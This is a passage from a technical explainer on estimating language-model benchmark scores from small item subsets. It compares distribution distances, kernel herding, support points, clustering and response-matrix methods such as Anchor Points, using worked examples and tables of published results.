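For the Wasserstein distance, take any plan $\gamma$ that turns the subset into the full set. Because the plan moves the right weight out of and into every item, the gap equals the average change in $f$ along its moves:

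$$\bar f_S - \bar f_U = \sum_{x,y}\gamma(x,y)\,[f(x) - f(y)]$$

Let $L_f$ be the steepest slope of $f$, meaning the most that accuracy can change per unit of distance. Each bracket is then at most $L_f\,d(x,y)$, and choosing the cheapest plan gives

$$|\bar f_S - \bar f_U| \le L_f\,W(S,U)$$

For example, suppose the only feature is the share of source models that get an item right. If the target model's accuracy changes at most twice as fast as that share, a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 between the subset and the full set means that its accuracy on the two differs by at most two percentage points.

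The MMD bound works for functions made by adding up bumps, $f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,k(z_i,x)$, where each bump is centred on some point $z_i$. The size, or norm, of such a function is

$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\,k(z_i,z_j)}$$

The bumps behave like vectors whose inner product is given by the kernel, so $f(x)$ is the inner product of $f$ with the bump centred on $x$. Let $\mu_S$ be the average of the bumps centred on the subset's items, and $\mu_U$ the same for the full set. Then $\bar f_S - \bar f_U$ is the inner product of $f$ with $\mu_S - \mu_U$. Expanding the squared length of $\mu_S - \mu_U$ gives the three averages in the MMD formula, so its length is the MMD. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, which is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and therefore

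$$|\bar f_S - \bar f_U| \le \|f\|_k\,\mathrm{MMD}(S,U)$$

The two sides are equal for a function proportional to $\mu_S - \mu_U$. Researchers call it the witness function, and it can help locate where two collections differ.

Both bounds assume that accuracy depends only on the features, so that two items with the same features are equally hard for the model. They also assume that accuracy changes gradually, which is often false. "Can I get my refund in dollars?" and "Can I get my refund in euros?" have very similar embeddings, but a model might answer one correctly and fail the other every time. If two such items are 0.05 apart, the steepest slope is at least 20, so even a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 allows a gap of 100 points. If accuracy jumps abruptly, both the slope and the norm under a Gaussian kernel are infinite. The bounds then still hold, but they are too loose to rule out any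 accuracy gap.

The evaluator also doesn't know the slope or the norm, and estimating either would require the target model's results on the items left out of the subset. If accuracy lies between 0 and 1, the gap is at most the total variation, with no smoothness assumption. But when the embeddings are distinct, this bound only guarantees a gap of at most 99 percentage points for a subset of 100 items out of 10,000.

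In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) apply the Cauchy–Schwarz argument to model responses. They describe each item by the scores of a few earlier models and use linear regression to predict its average difficulty from those scores. The distance between the subset's average scores and the full set's then bounds the shift in difficulty that the regression explains. This distance is also an MMD with the dot product as its kernel. If the earlier models' scores explain half of the variance in difficulty, even a perfect match on the average scores leaves the other half to chance. This guarantee is weaker than a bound on the whole error, but the evaluator can estimate how much of the variance the regression explains.

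### A subset that misses 2% of the data

Suppose a very large full set has one feature, which is 0 for 98% of the items and 1 for the other 2%. A subset of 100 items contains only items with feature 0. The target model gets 95% of the feature-0 items right and 10% of the feature-1 items, and it gets exactly 95 of the 100 subset items right. The subset estimate is 95.0%, but the score on the full set is 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 10 = 93.3%.

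To match the full set, 2% of the subset's weight has to move a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.02. For MMD with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the similarity between the two kinds of items is $e^{-1/2}$, or about 0.607. The formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 0.02^2 \times 2\,(1 - e^{-1/2}) \approx 0.000315$$

These numbers look tiny, but a number can only be small compared with something else. The obvious comparison is with random subsets of the same size. For squared MMD, their average has a simple formula, because $\mu_S$ is the mean of a random sample and its error follows the same rule as the error of an average score:

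$$\mathrm{E}\left[\mathrm{MMD}^2\right] = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}\,\left(\bar k_{\text{self}} - \bar k_{\text{pairs}}\right)$$

Here $\bar k_{\text{self}}$ is the average similarity of an item to itself, which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel, and $\bar k_{\text{pairs}}$ is the average similarity over all pairs in the full set. In the example, the bracketed term is 0.0154, so a random subset of 100 items has an average squared MMD of about 0.000154. The table gives the same comparison for the other distances.

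| Distance | Subset with none of the 2% | Average for random subsets of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| Wasserstein | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| Squared MMD, width 1 | 0.000315 | 0.000154 |
| Squared energy distance | 0.0008 | 0.00039 |

By every measure, the subset is about twice as far from the full set as an average random draw. The raw squared MMD is 200 times larger with a kernel width of 0.1 (0.0008) than with a width of 10 (0.000004), but its ratio to the random baseline is the same.

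About 27% of random subsets here are at least twice as far from the full set as average, either because they contain none of the rare items or because they contain four or more. A subset with none is as far away as a subset with four, and their errors in the score are the same size in opposite directions. Yet the subset with four may well expose the model's worst failure, while the subset with none gives no information about it.

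The bounds hold in this example. The steepest slope is 0.85, and 0.85 × 0.02 gives 1.7 points, exactly the true gap. If the rare items were at 0.01 instead of 1, so that they looked almost identical to the others, and the accuracies stayed the same, the Wasserstein distance would fall to 0.0002 but the gap would still be 1.7 points. An evaluator who assumed a slope of 1 would then predict a gap of at most 0.02 points, which is too small by a factor of 85.

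A real embedding makes the missing group harder to detect, because the other items vary too. Suppose the average similarity between items under a Gaussian kernel is 0.6, which is plausible with the median heuristic. Random subsets of 100 items then have an average squared MMD of about 0.4/100, or 0.004. Leaving out a 2% group adds at most $0.02^2 \times 2 = 0.0008$ on average, even if the group is completely unlike everything else. Ordinary variation between random draws could easily hide an increase of that size.

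A small distance is therefore weak evidence that a subset covers everything in the full set. A distance well above what random subsets of the same size produce is better evidence of a problem, although the subset may differ only in features that don't affect the score.

### Computing a random baseline

For the energy distance, the baseline is the average distance between pairs in the full set, divided by $n$ and multiplied by the same finite-set correction. The Wasserstein distance has no equally simple formula, but the evaluator can draw a thousand random subsets, compute the distance for each and see where the proposed subset's distance falls among them. This gives the whole range of distances, which is more useful than the average.

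Brustle and colleagues proved general limits that don't require simulation. For one feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the number of items needed to get within a given distance grows with the inverse square of that distance and doesn't depend on the size of the full set. For $\ell$ such features at once, this number includes an extra term that grows only with the logarithm of $\ell$. They also showed that drawing without replacement gives an average distance no larger than drawing with replacement.

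The guarantee for a single draw is loose. The chance that a random subset's distance exceeds the average by $t$ or more is at most $\exp(-t^2 n/4)$. With 1,000 items, this guarantees only that at most 5% of subsets exceed the average by 0.11 or more, which is a large margin on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulation on the actual data will usually give a much tighter limit.

A baseline, such as a random draw of the same size, can also make a distance easier to interpret. Van Duinen and colleagues searched for the 30 years with the smallest sliced Wasserstein distance from all 180. Their best selection for the Netherlands had a distance of 0.93, against about 2.9 for a typical random draw of 30 years. A typical random draw would need 140 years to get as close. For Europe, with 211 variables, it would need 130 years to match the best 30-year selection. The official selection of 36 years that European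 grid operators used in 2025 was about 2.5 times as far from the full set as that best European selection.

They also computed the distance separately for winter and summer and kept the larger of the two, because a summer with too much wind could otherwise make up for a winter with too little. An evaluator could do the same with a benchmark's subjects. Yao and colleagues found a similar problem with scores. At 200 prompts, one of their methods for choosing diverse prompts had the lowest overall error of those tested, averaging 4.8% of the true score. Its average error within the five capabilities they measured, such as coding and mathematics, was 20.2%, but these errors were in different directions and mostly cancelled out in the overall score.

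### Tests on real subsets

Few studies directly test whether subsets whose distributions lie closer to the full set's give more accurate scores. An early one, by Iooss, used 90 records of nuclear reactor shutdowns, each with 25 measurements. A simple statistical model predicted whether the level of radioactive iodine in the cooling water would pass a threshold. Testing the model on each record in turn, after fitting it to the other 89, gave an error rate of 18%. Iooss then chose test subsets with a small energy distance from the full data. Subsets containing 10% to 35% of the records gave error rates reasonably close to 18%, while the error rates from random subsets varied enormously.

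This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. A subset with 10% of the records has nine records, so its measured error rate can only change in steps of about 11 percentage points. Iooss also compared only one chosen subset at each size with the whole range of random ones, and a few chosen subsets could come close partly by luck.

*SOTS* (2026) tracked the sliced Wasserstein distance alongside accuracy, but for subsets used to train a classifier rather than to test one. The accuracy advantage over random selection peaked at 8.2 percentage points with about 5% of the data, where the distance was also falling fastest. At 35%, the distance rose slightly and accuracy stalled. But larger subsets tend to have smaller distances and train better classifiers, so much of the overall match between distance and accuracy would appear even if distance had no effect on accuracy. A good training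 subset also isn't necessarily a good test subset, because a classifier can learn a rule from a few examples without seeing them in their true proportions.

The largest direct test uses distances between model responses. Ling, Zhong and colleagues used a method they called BestRand, which draws 128 random subsets from a pool and keeps the one whose average scores for five earlier models are closest to the pool's. They measured the estimation gap on other models, repeating the process 10,000 times on each of 70 benchmarks. These are the average gaps for subsets with 20% of the items.

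| Benchmarks | Random subset (points) | Closest of 128 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 44 text | 2.11 | 1.73 |
| 16 multimodal | 1.96 | 1.71 |
| 10 agent | 3.65 | 3.14 |

So subsets with a smaller distance from the full set had 13% to 18% less error. For the text benchmarks, the standard error formula implies that a random subset would need about 27% of the items to do as well as BestRand with 20%. The method also made very bad draws less common.

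However, this method needs results from five earlier models on a pool four times the size of the subset. At this setting, the pool is 80% of the benchmark, so running those models takes as much compute as four full evaluations. If nobody has already collected those results, and all the models take the same compute to run, the saving of seven percentage points per target model makes up for this only after more than 50 target models. For a few models, drawing a larger random subset would take less compute.

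Features that don't use responses have a mixed record. Ling, Zhong and colleagues tested four methods that select items from their text alone and found that they generally made much larger errors. Yao and colleagues selected 70 to 200 prompts from 35 pooled benchmarks and found that a method based on text embeddings beat random selection. The tasks are quite different. Covering 35 benchmarks with so few prompts depends largely on telling their subjects apart, and text is good for that. Within one benchmark, a question's wording is probably a weaker clue to its difficulty.

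### Matching inputs and scores together in ChartAct

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between matching the inputs and matching the scores. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ChartAct*, built a benchmark of 1,440 questions about interactive charts, where a model has to hover, click or scroll to find the answer. Each question comes in two versions, with the chart either alone on a page or inside a busy dashboard. For models that were expensive to run, they chose 300 questions from each version by minimising

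$$\mathcal{L}(S) = 5\,\Delta_{\text{acc}} + 2\,\Delta_{\text{gap}} + 2\,\Delta_{\text{diff}} + 1.2\,\Delta_{\text{type}}$$

All four terms compare the subset with the full set, and the first three use the results of eight source models.

| Term | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ | Average absolute difference in each source model's accuracy |
| $\Delta_{\text{gap}}$ | Average absolute change in the accuracy gap between each pair of source models |
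| $\Delta_{\text{diff}}$ | Sum of absolute differences in the shares of questions that 0, 1, …, 8 source models solved |
| $\Delta_{\text{type}}$ | Sum of absolute differences in the shares of chart types, such as line, bar and pie |

The last two terms, one over difficulty and one over content, are total variation distances without the factor of one half. The second term overlaps with the first, since matching every model's accuracy also matches every gap. When the match is imperfect, the second term favours subsets that make all the models look slightly better or slightly worse together, which keeps their ranking intact. Huang and colleagues don't derive the weights from theory, and different weights would lead to a different subset.

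On the eight source models, the average error was 0.06 points for charts alone and 0.13 for dashboards, the largest error was 0.22 points, and the ranking didn't change. With 300 questions, accuracy can only move in steps of a third of a point, so these errors are about as small as a subset of that size allows. A random subset of 300 would have a standard error of about 2.6 points for a model that gets half the questions right.

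But these are the models whose results the search was matching, so their errors are weak evidence of how accurate the subset is for others. Huang and colleagues used the subset to evaluate three stronger or more expensive models and reported the results as estimates for the whole benchmark, without a full run to check any of them. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 is the most doubtful. It scored 83.7% on the dashboard subset, while the best source model scored 56.6% on the full dashboard set. Claude presumably solved many questions that few or none of the source models could. The source models' results can't distinguish harder from easier questions among those that all eight failed. The objective controls how many such questions enter the subset and influences the mix of chart types, but Claude's score also depends on which of these questions are selected.

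Huang and colleagues also chose the two subsets separately, so for these three models the drop from plain charts to dashboards is partly due to the different questions. They acknowledge this and describe those drops as estimates rather than paired comparisons. Using the same 300 questions for both versions would have removed the problem, though the subset would probably have matched each full set slightly less closely.

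## Choosing items by their content

Evaluators can use a distribution distance to judge an existing subset or to choose a new one. Content-based methods choose items by their text, images or other features, without using source models' results, so they work on a benchmark that no model has been run on yet. Most are designed to select a few items that can represent many others.

### Kernel herding

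Kernel herding builds a subset one item at a time, always adding the item that leaves the squared MMD lowest. Chen, Welling and Smola proposed it in *Super-Samples from Kernel Herding* (2012) as a way to replace a large random sample with a much smaller one.

Suppose the subset already has $T$ items, $x_1, \dots, x_T$. If the evaluator adds a candidate $x$, the parts of the squared MMD that depend on $x$ are

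$$\frac{k(x,x) + 2\sum_{t=1}^{T} k(x,x_t)}{(T+1)^2} - \frac{2}{(T+1)N}\sum_{y \in U} k(x,y)$$

With a Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x)$ is 1 for every item, so it doesn't affect the choice. Dividing the rest by $2/(T+1)$ and reversing the sign gives the herding rule, which is to add the item with the highest value of

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y \in U} k(x,y) - \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=1}^{T} k(x,x_t)$$

The first term is high for items that resemble much of the full set. The second lowers the value of items that resemble those already in the subset.

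In this example, the full set has five items with the feature values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9, and the Gaussian kernel has a width of 2. Items one unit apart then have a similarity of 0.88, and items four units apart have 0.14. The table gives $h(x)$ at each step, with the highest value in bold.

| Item | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.442 | 0.001 | 0.147 |
| 2 | **0.500** | – | – |
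| 4 | 0.422 | 0.119 | **0.175** |
| 8 | 0.406 | **0.401** | – |
| 9 | 0.386 | 0.385 | 0.091 |

Item 2 joins the subset first because it has close neighbours on both sides. Item 1 then drops from second place to last because it is so similar to item 2. Item 8 joins second and item 4 third.

The squared MMD falls from 0.430 with one item to 0.030 with two, but rises to 0.046 with three. Any third item would have made the match worse, and item 4 worsens it least. The best three items are 1, 4 and 9, with a squared MMD of 0.013, but herding can't reach them because it never removes an item. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each step is the best one given the earlier steps, but that the whole subset may not be the best of its size. The evaluator can, however, extend a subset later and keep all the results collected so far. Herding's three items still match much better than a random three,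 which would have an average squared MMD of 0.095.

Chen and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the MMD of a herded subset of $n$ items shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the MMD of a random subset shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Roughly, 30 herded items could then achieve the same MMD as 900 random ones.

Evaluators shouldn't expect savings like that on a benchmark. The proof is about MMD, and inferring an accurate score from a small MMD still depends on the smoothness assumption described earlier. The rate also omits a constant that can be very large when few items resemble each other.

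### Support points

Support points are a set of $n$ points that minimises the energy distance to the full set. Mak and Joseph described them in *Support points* (2016). Unlike herding, the method places all the points at once and can put them anywhere in the feature space. The energy distance is small when the points lie near the data but far from each other, so they spread out across the full set.

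For the five items above, the best two support points are 2 and 8, and the best three are 1, 4 and 9. Going from two points to three changes the whole set, so an evaluator who had already tested items 2 and 8 would have to start again.

In this example the support points coincide with real items, but with several features they usually don't. *Unconstrained support points can leave a convex support* (2026) shows that they can even fall outside the convex region that contains the data. An evaluator can't use a point that doesn't correspond to a question, so Iooss replaced each support point with the nearest real record. That record may be some distance away, and the final subset no longer has the smallest possible energy distance.

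In *Model predictivity assessment*, Fekhari, Iooss and colleagues (2022) avoided this step by choosing among the real items from the start. They added one item at a time to keep the energy distance low, which is almost the same as herding with a different kernel. This requires computing the distance between every pair of items. They saw that as an obstacle for very large datasets, but it is manageable for most benchmarks.

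### Tests on nuclear data

Iooss used the nearest-record method in the reactor-shutdown test described earlier. The chosen subsets, with 10% to 35% of the records, gave error rates close to the reference of 18%, while the error rates from random subsets varied widely. Iooss also tried larger subsets, with up to 66% of the records.

The results for the larger subsets are hard to interpret because Iooss fitted a new model each time to the records outside the subset. With 66% of the records in the test subset, only about 31 were left to fit a model with 25 variables. A wrong estimate at that size could be due to a worse model, even if the subset was representative.

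Luck and stratification may both explain part of the result for the smaller subsets. Iooss chose records separately from above and below the iodine threshold, which kept the two outcomes in their original proportions. One small dataset can't show how much the support points contributed.

In larger tests, Fekhari and colleagues compared herding and support points with a space-filling method, which keeps adding points far from those already chosen. They used three mathematical functions for which a million random points gave an almost exact answer. Herding and support points generally needed fewer test points than the space-filling method to get close to that answer, but support points tended to make the models look better than they were.

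Fekhari and colleagues also used 1,000 runs of a program that simulates a reactor accident. When the test set contained 10% to 45% of the runs, the quality estimate from herding was close to the median of 1,000 random splits. Support points gave higher estimates at these sizes and lower ones from 50% upwards. Some of the small random test sets gave much lower estimates than the rest. Herding thus behaved like a typical random draw, without the risk of an unlucky one. This is useful, but much less than the theory seems to imply. The true quality of the models in this case is unknown. The kernel's width also strongly affected which points herding chose.

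### Clustering with cluster-size weights

Clustering is probably the easiest of these methods to apply to text. The evaluator embeds every item and groups the embeddings with an algorithm such as k-means. This algorithm starts with $k$ centres, assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The evaluator then tests the real item nearest each centre. If cluster $c$ has $N_c$ items and the target model scores $y_c$ on its representative, the estimate is

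$$\hat p = \sum_{c=1}^{k}\frac{N_c}{N}\,y_c$$

In the five-item example, two clusters would be {1, 2, 4} and {8, 9}, with items 2 and 8 as representatives and weights of 60% and 40%.

When every item is assigned to its nearest representative, the Wasserstein distance between the weighted subset and the full set is the average distance from an item to its representative. In the example it is (1 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.8, and no other weights on items 2 and 8 would make it smaller. By the earlier bound, the error in the score is at most 0.8 times the steepest slope of the target model's accuracy. The k-medoids algorithm looks for the representatives that minimise the average distance.

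Taking the central item of each cluster can bias the estimate. If typical questions are easier than unusual ones, the chosen items will be too easy, and the weights won't correct for this. Drawing a random item from each cluster removes the bias, because the method is then stratified sampling with the clusters as strata.

*Less is more* (2026) tested clustering on a large set of questions about mobile-phone network standards, using embeddings from a language model with extra training in that field. A subset with 10% of the questions changed accuracy by less than 2% on average and kept the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Clustering did better than random sampling. This is encouraging for specialised benchmarks, although 10% of a large benchmark may be enough questions for a random subset to do well too.

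### Scales++ and rated demands

Two chemistry questions can have similar wording even if one requires only recall and the other several steps of reasoning. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) therefore described each item by what it demands of a model. GPT-4o rated every item from 0 to 5 on 16 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science. The researchers then compressed these ratings to three dimensions, grouped the items with k-means, and weighted each cluster's representatives by the cluster's size.

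They also used the ratings to predict the results on untested items. For each scale, they fitted a curve that relates the target model's chance of a right answer to the rated demand, using its results on the subset. Averaging the 16 predictions for each untested item gave a second estimate of the score. The final estimate gives the clustering result a weight of

$$\lambda = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + v}$$

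and the curves the rest, where $b$ is the estimated bias of the curves and $v$ is the estimated variance of the clustering result. The more biased the curves appear to be, the less they count.

The main test used 28,659 items from the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The 95 newest of 395 models were the targets, and the other 300 were source models for the rival methods that need a response matrix. Random subsets kept the six benchmarks in their original proportions. Scales++ Lite is a cheaper version in which a small neural network predicts GPT-4o's ratings. The table gives the average estimation gap in points.

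| Subset | Items | Random | Best method using source models | Scales++ | Scales++ Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 71 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5% | 143 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 287 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 2% | 573 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Scales++ had a clear advantage over random sampling only with 71 items, and the advantage was gone by 573 items. Results on the individual benchmarks were mixed, and random sampling was sometimes the best method.

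Bean and colleagues stress that 16 ratings per item take about 18 times fewer model calls than running 300 source models. But random sampling requires no preparation. By the square-root rule, about 120 random items would match the 71 items chosen by Scales++, so Scales++ saves around 50 items per target model. The ratings take about 459,000 calls. If a rating takes as much compute as an answer, the evaluator would have to test some 9,000 target models before Scales++ saved any compute overall. The Lite version is much more practical, since it rated the whole leaderboard in under 20 minutes.

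Bean and colleagues also tested the method on Humanity's Last Exam, using six recent models. With 1% of the questions, the average gap was 3.5 points for Scales++ and 5.3 for random sampling. With 2%, or about 50 questions, the gaps were 2.9 and 3.2, a difference well within the noise. Clustering alone had a gap of 3.4 points at that size, so any advantage Scales++ had came from the curves, not the choice of questions. They then published the questions that had given the best predictions. That list depends partly on those six models' results, so the gap may be larger for new models.

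### EffiEval and neuron coverage

In *EffiEval*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) ran one model, the indicator, on every item and recorded which of its neurons contributed most to each answer. They first chose the item with the most such neurons, then repeatedly added the item that contributed the most new ones. For example, if one question uses neurons 1 to 4, another uses 1 to 3 and a third uses 5 and 6, the method takes the first question and then the third.

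The method doesn't use right and wrong answers, but it requires one full run of the indicator and access to the indicator's internal calculations. Wang and colleagues mostly used Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, which costs little to run compared with a frontier model.

They tested 17 models on subsets of 100 items from four benchmarks, including ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene). Their k-means baseline clustered text embeddings.

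| Benchmark | Random τ | k-means τ | EffiEval τ | Random gap | k-means gap | EffiEval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.874 | 0.870 | 0.959 | 2.88 | 2.76 | 4.07 |
| ARC | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.874 | 2.88 | 2.78 | 2.27 |
| HellaSwag | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.925 | 3.35 | 3.30 | 3.09 |
| MMLU | 0.858 | 0.865 | 0.891 | 3.59 | 4.59 | 3.45 |

Clustering the text made little difference to the rankings, and on MMLU it made the scores less accurate. EffiEval ranked the models better than random subsets on all four benchmarks. The 17 models form 136 pairs, and EffiEval's advantage was about six more correctly ordered pairs on GSM8K and less than one on ARC. But its scores on GSM8K were less accurate than those from random subsets. One likely reason is that the method is designed to include every kind of neuron activity, not to keep common and rare kinds in proportion. Wang and colleagues care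 mainly about rankings and don't consider the lower accuracy a serious fault.

The choice of indicator is a bigger problem. With 2,082 MMLU questions, random subsets had a gap of 0.94 points and a τ of 0.968. EffiEval matched that gap and had a τ of 0.985 when Llama was the indicator. With Qwen2.5, the gap was 10.85 points and τ fell to 0.888. Wang and colleagues explain that the Qwen indicators selected some questions that were so easy they didn't distinguish between models. An evaluator with a new benchmark wouldn't know which indicator to trust without running several models on the full set.

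### Facility location across 35 benchmarks

Yao and colleagues used text embeddings to choose prompts from 35 benchmarks together, with 61,498 prompts in all. Their method is called facility location, after the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer is near one. If $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between prompts $i$ and $j$, the method looks for a subset with a high value of

$$f(S) = \sum_{i \in U}\max_{j \in S} w_{ij}$$

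The function $f$ measures how similar each prompt in the full set is to its closest match in the subset. A greedy search, which adds the prompt that raises $f$ most at each step, reaches at least 63% of the highest possible value of $f$. This guarantee applies only to similarity and doesn't limit the error in the model's estimated score.

They tested 18 models. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true score, both overall and within five capabilities such as coding and mathematics. The k-centre method keeps adding the prompt farthest from those already chosen. All the methods except random selection use the same text embeddings.

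| Method | 80 prompts, overall | 80 prompts, by capability | 200 prompts, overall | 200 prompts, by capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.4 | 21.3 | 7.9 | 17.4 |
| k-centre | 13.9 | 29.0 | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| k-means | 8.0 | 25.4 | 6.1 | 14.1 |
| Facility location | 5.0 | 14.1 | 5.3 | 11.3 |

With the same embeddings, facility location did much better than random selection, but k-centre had a larger overall error than random selection. Items chosen to be as different as possible from each other tend to be unusual, so they represent the full set poorly.

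The random baseline may also be too weak. Its overall error fell only from 8.4% to 7.9% between 80 and 200 prompts, whereas ordinary sampling error would have fallen to about 5.3%. This suggests another source of error, probably that the random subsets missed whole benchmarks. MMLU and MMLU-Pro contain over 40% of the prompts, but the overall score counts every benchmark equally. Random draws within each benchmark would be a fairer comparison. Facility location had an advantage here because Yao and colleagues set the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, which discourages the search from concentrating on one benchmark. But a version without this rule also beat random selection comfortably.

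The method also depends partly on model results. It keeps only each prompt's strongest similarities, and Yao and colleagues used the scores of 12 models to decide how many to keep.

### Does similar content mean similar results?

All these methods assume that items with similar content give similar information about a model. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, tested this on four language benchmarks with 8 to 14 models each. They compared the similarity of two prompts' embeddings with the similarity of the models' results on them. Similar text explained some of the similarity in results, but they concluded that shared failure points among the models were the more likely cause.

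They also showed that models' results on different prompts are related by more than chance. Their test shuffled each model's results across the prompts, which removes any difference in difficulty between prompts. Any benchmark with some easy and some hard questions would probably pass this test, so passing doesn't show that the relation comes from content.

Even when content predicts results, the gain from using it to choose items can be small. Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions right in half of a benchmark's subjects and 70% in the other half. Its overall accuracy is 80%, and the variance of a single outcome is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The difference between the two groups of subjects accounts for only 0.1² = 0.01 of that, or about 6%. A sample of 94 items stratified by subject would therefore estimate accuracy about as precisely as 100 items chosen at random. If the two accuracies were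 90% and 20%, the difference would account for about half of the variance, and 51 stratified items would be enough.

This may be why embeddings help more across a large collection of benchmarks than within one. In *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), text embeddings sorted questions by subject almost as well as the best method, while measures from earlier work on efficient evaluation failed to recover the subjects. But a method that sorts questions well by subject may still not predict which ones a model will get wrong.

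Text similarity can miss differences in difficulty. Yao and colleagues, for example, used the embeddings to rank the 35 benchmarks, starting with the most representative, then those that added the most to it. MMLU came first, and MMLU-Pro came 25th because MMLU already covered most of its content. Yet MMLU-Pro is deliberately harder, and a model that does very well on MMLU may still get many MMLU-Pro questions wrong.

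The strongest argument for content-based methods is that they work without a response matrix, as with a new or private benchmark. The subset also can't inherit the blind spots of old models. Ling and colleagues suggest that this may make content-based methods more robust when new models behave differently, but warn that using less information can make the estimates less stable. The four text-based methods that Ling, Zhong and colleagues tested had large errors, which supports that warning.

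An evaluator with no source models should probably use the embeddings only to form clusters, then draw at least two random items from each cluster and weight each cluster's average score by its size. This stratified estimate is unbiased even if the clusters are poor, and the evaluator can calculate its standard error, which a single herded subset doesn't provide.

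## Choosing items by how earlier models answered them

Content-based methods predict from an item's text which models will get it right. If source models have already answered the items, the response matrix shows which of them were right. Two questions that look nothing alike may still give the same information, because the same models answer both correctly.

### Redundancy in the response matrix

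Here is an invented response matrix with five source models and six items, where 1 means a right answer.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Items 1, 2 and 3 have identical columns, and so do items 4 and 5. The evaluator can therefore reconstruct the whole matrix from items 1, 4 and 6. Weighting these items by 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 also reproduces every source model's score exactly. If a new model gets items 1 and 6 right and item 4 wrong, its estimated score is 3/6 + 1/6, or 67%.

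The estimate assumes that these matches also hold for the new model, and matches across only five source models are weak evidence for that. If every answer were a coin flip, two unrelated items would match across all five models one time in 32, so in a benchmark of 1,000 items each item would match about 31 others by chance. With 30 models, such matches would practically disappear, except among items that nearly every model gets right or nearly every model gets wrong.

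Columns in real benchmarks are rarely identical, but many are close to weighted sums of a few basic columns. The number of basic columns needed is called the rank of the matrix. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues measured this in *Anchor Points* (2023), using six language tasks and 87 model-prompt pairs. Two to seven basic columns were enough to reproduce each model's confidence in the correct answer with an average error of 0.08 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this redundancy probably arises because stronger models do better on almost everything, so a low rank doesn't show that the items test the same skill.

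### Anchor Points

Vivek and colleagues used this redundancy to choose a few items, which they called anchor points, to stand for the rest. They worked with classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. For each source model and item, they took the model's confidence $p$ in the correct answer and converted it to a logit:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A confidence of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. Going from 90% to 99% therefore counts about as much as going from 50% to 90%. Without this step, confidences would bunch up near 0% and 100%, and the relationship between two items' confidences could be linear only over part of the range.

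The next step is to calculate the correlation $r_{ij}$ between the logits of items $i$ and $j$ across the source models, and to treat $1 - r_{ij}$ as the distance between the items. The k-medoids algorithm then looks for the set of anchors $S$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in U}\min_{j \in S}\,(1 - r_{ij})$$

Each item belongs to the cluster of the anchor it correlates with most strongly. To score a target model, the evaluator averages the model's confidence in the correct answer on the anchors, weighting each anchor by its cluster's share of the full set.

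This weighted score is meant only for ranking models. Two items can be perfectly correlated even though one is much harder, so an easy anchor may represent a cluster of hard items and put the score far above the model's true accuracy. Vivek and colleagues also tested a version that does estimate accuracy. It uses a separate linear regression for each untested item to predict the target model's confidence on that item from its confidence on the item's anchor.

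In the main test, they drew 10 of the 87 combinations at random as source models and ranked the other 77 using 1 to 30 items. They repeated this 100 times for each task. For each method, they plotted Kendall's τ against the number of items and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a perfect ranking at every size gives 1. These are the averages over the six tasks.

| Method | Area under the curve |
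|---|---|
| Anchor points, weighted score | 0.612 |
| Anchor points, regression | 0.571 |
| Random items | 0.528 |
| Clusters of embeddings from a model trained on the task | 0.523 |
| Clusters of embeddings from a general pretrained model | 0.327 |

The area is roughly the average τ over all sizes. At these small sizes, the formula for τ implies that the weighted anchors put about 19% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 24% for random items and 34% for the pretrained embeddings. Using confidence instead of right and wrong answers doesn't explain the anchors' advantage, because average confidence on random items did no better (0.522) than plain accuracy.

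The poor result for pretrained embeddings fits earlier evidence that similar wording is a weak guide to similar results. In a smaller study of six MMLU subjects, Vivek and colleagues found that high school physics and college physics shared more vocabulary than any other pair, but their questions were often not close neighbours when compared by models' answers.

The regression version can also predict a target model's individual answers, which they used to map where the model was likely to fail. With ten anchors, the predictions matched 80% of the target models' answers on average. Here, careful selection of anchors added almost nothing over a much simpler method, which matched 79%. That method tests the target model on ten random items, finds the source model with the most similar answers, and copies that model's answers to everything else.

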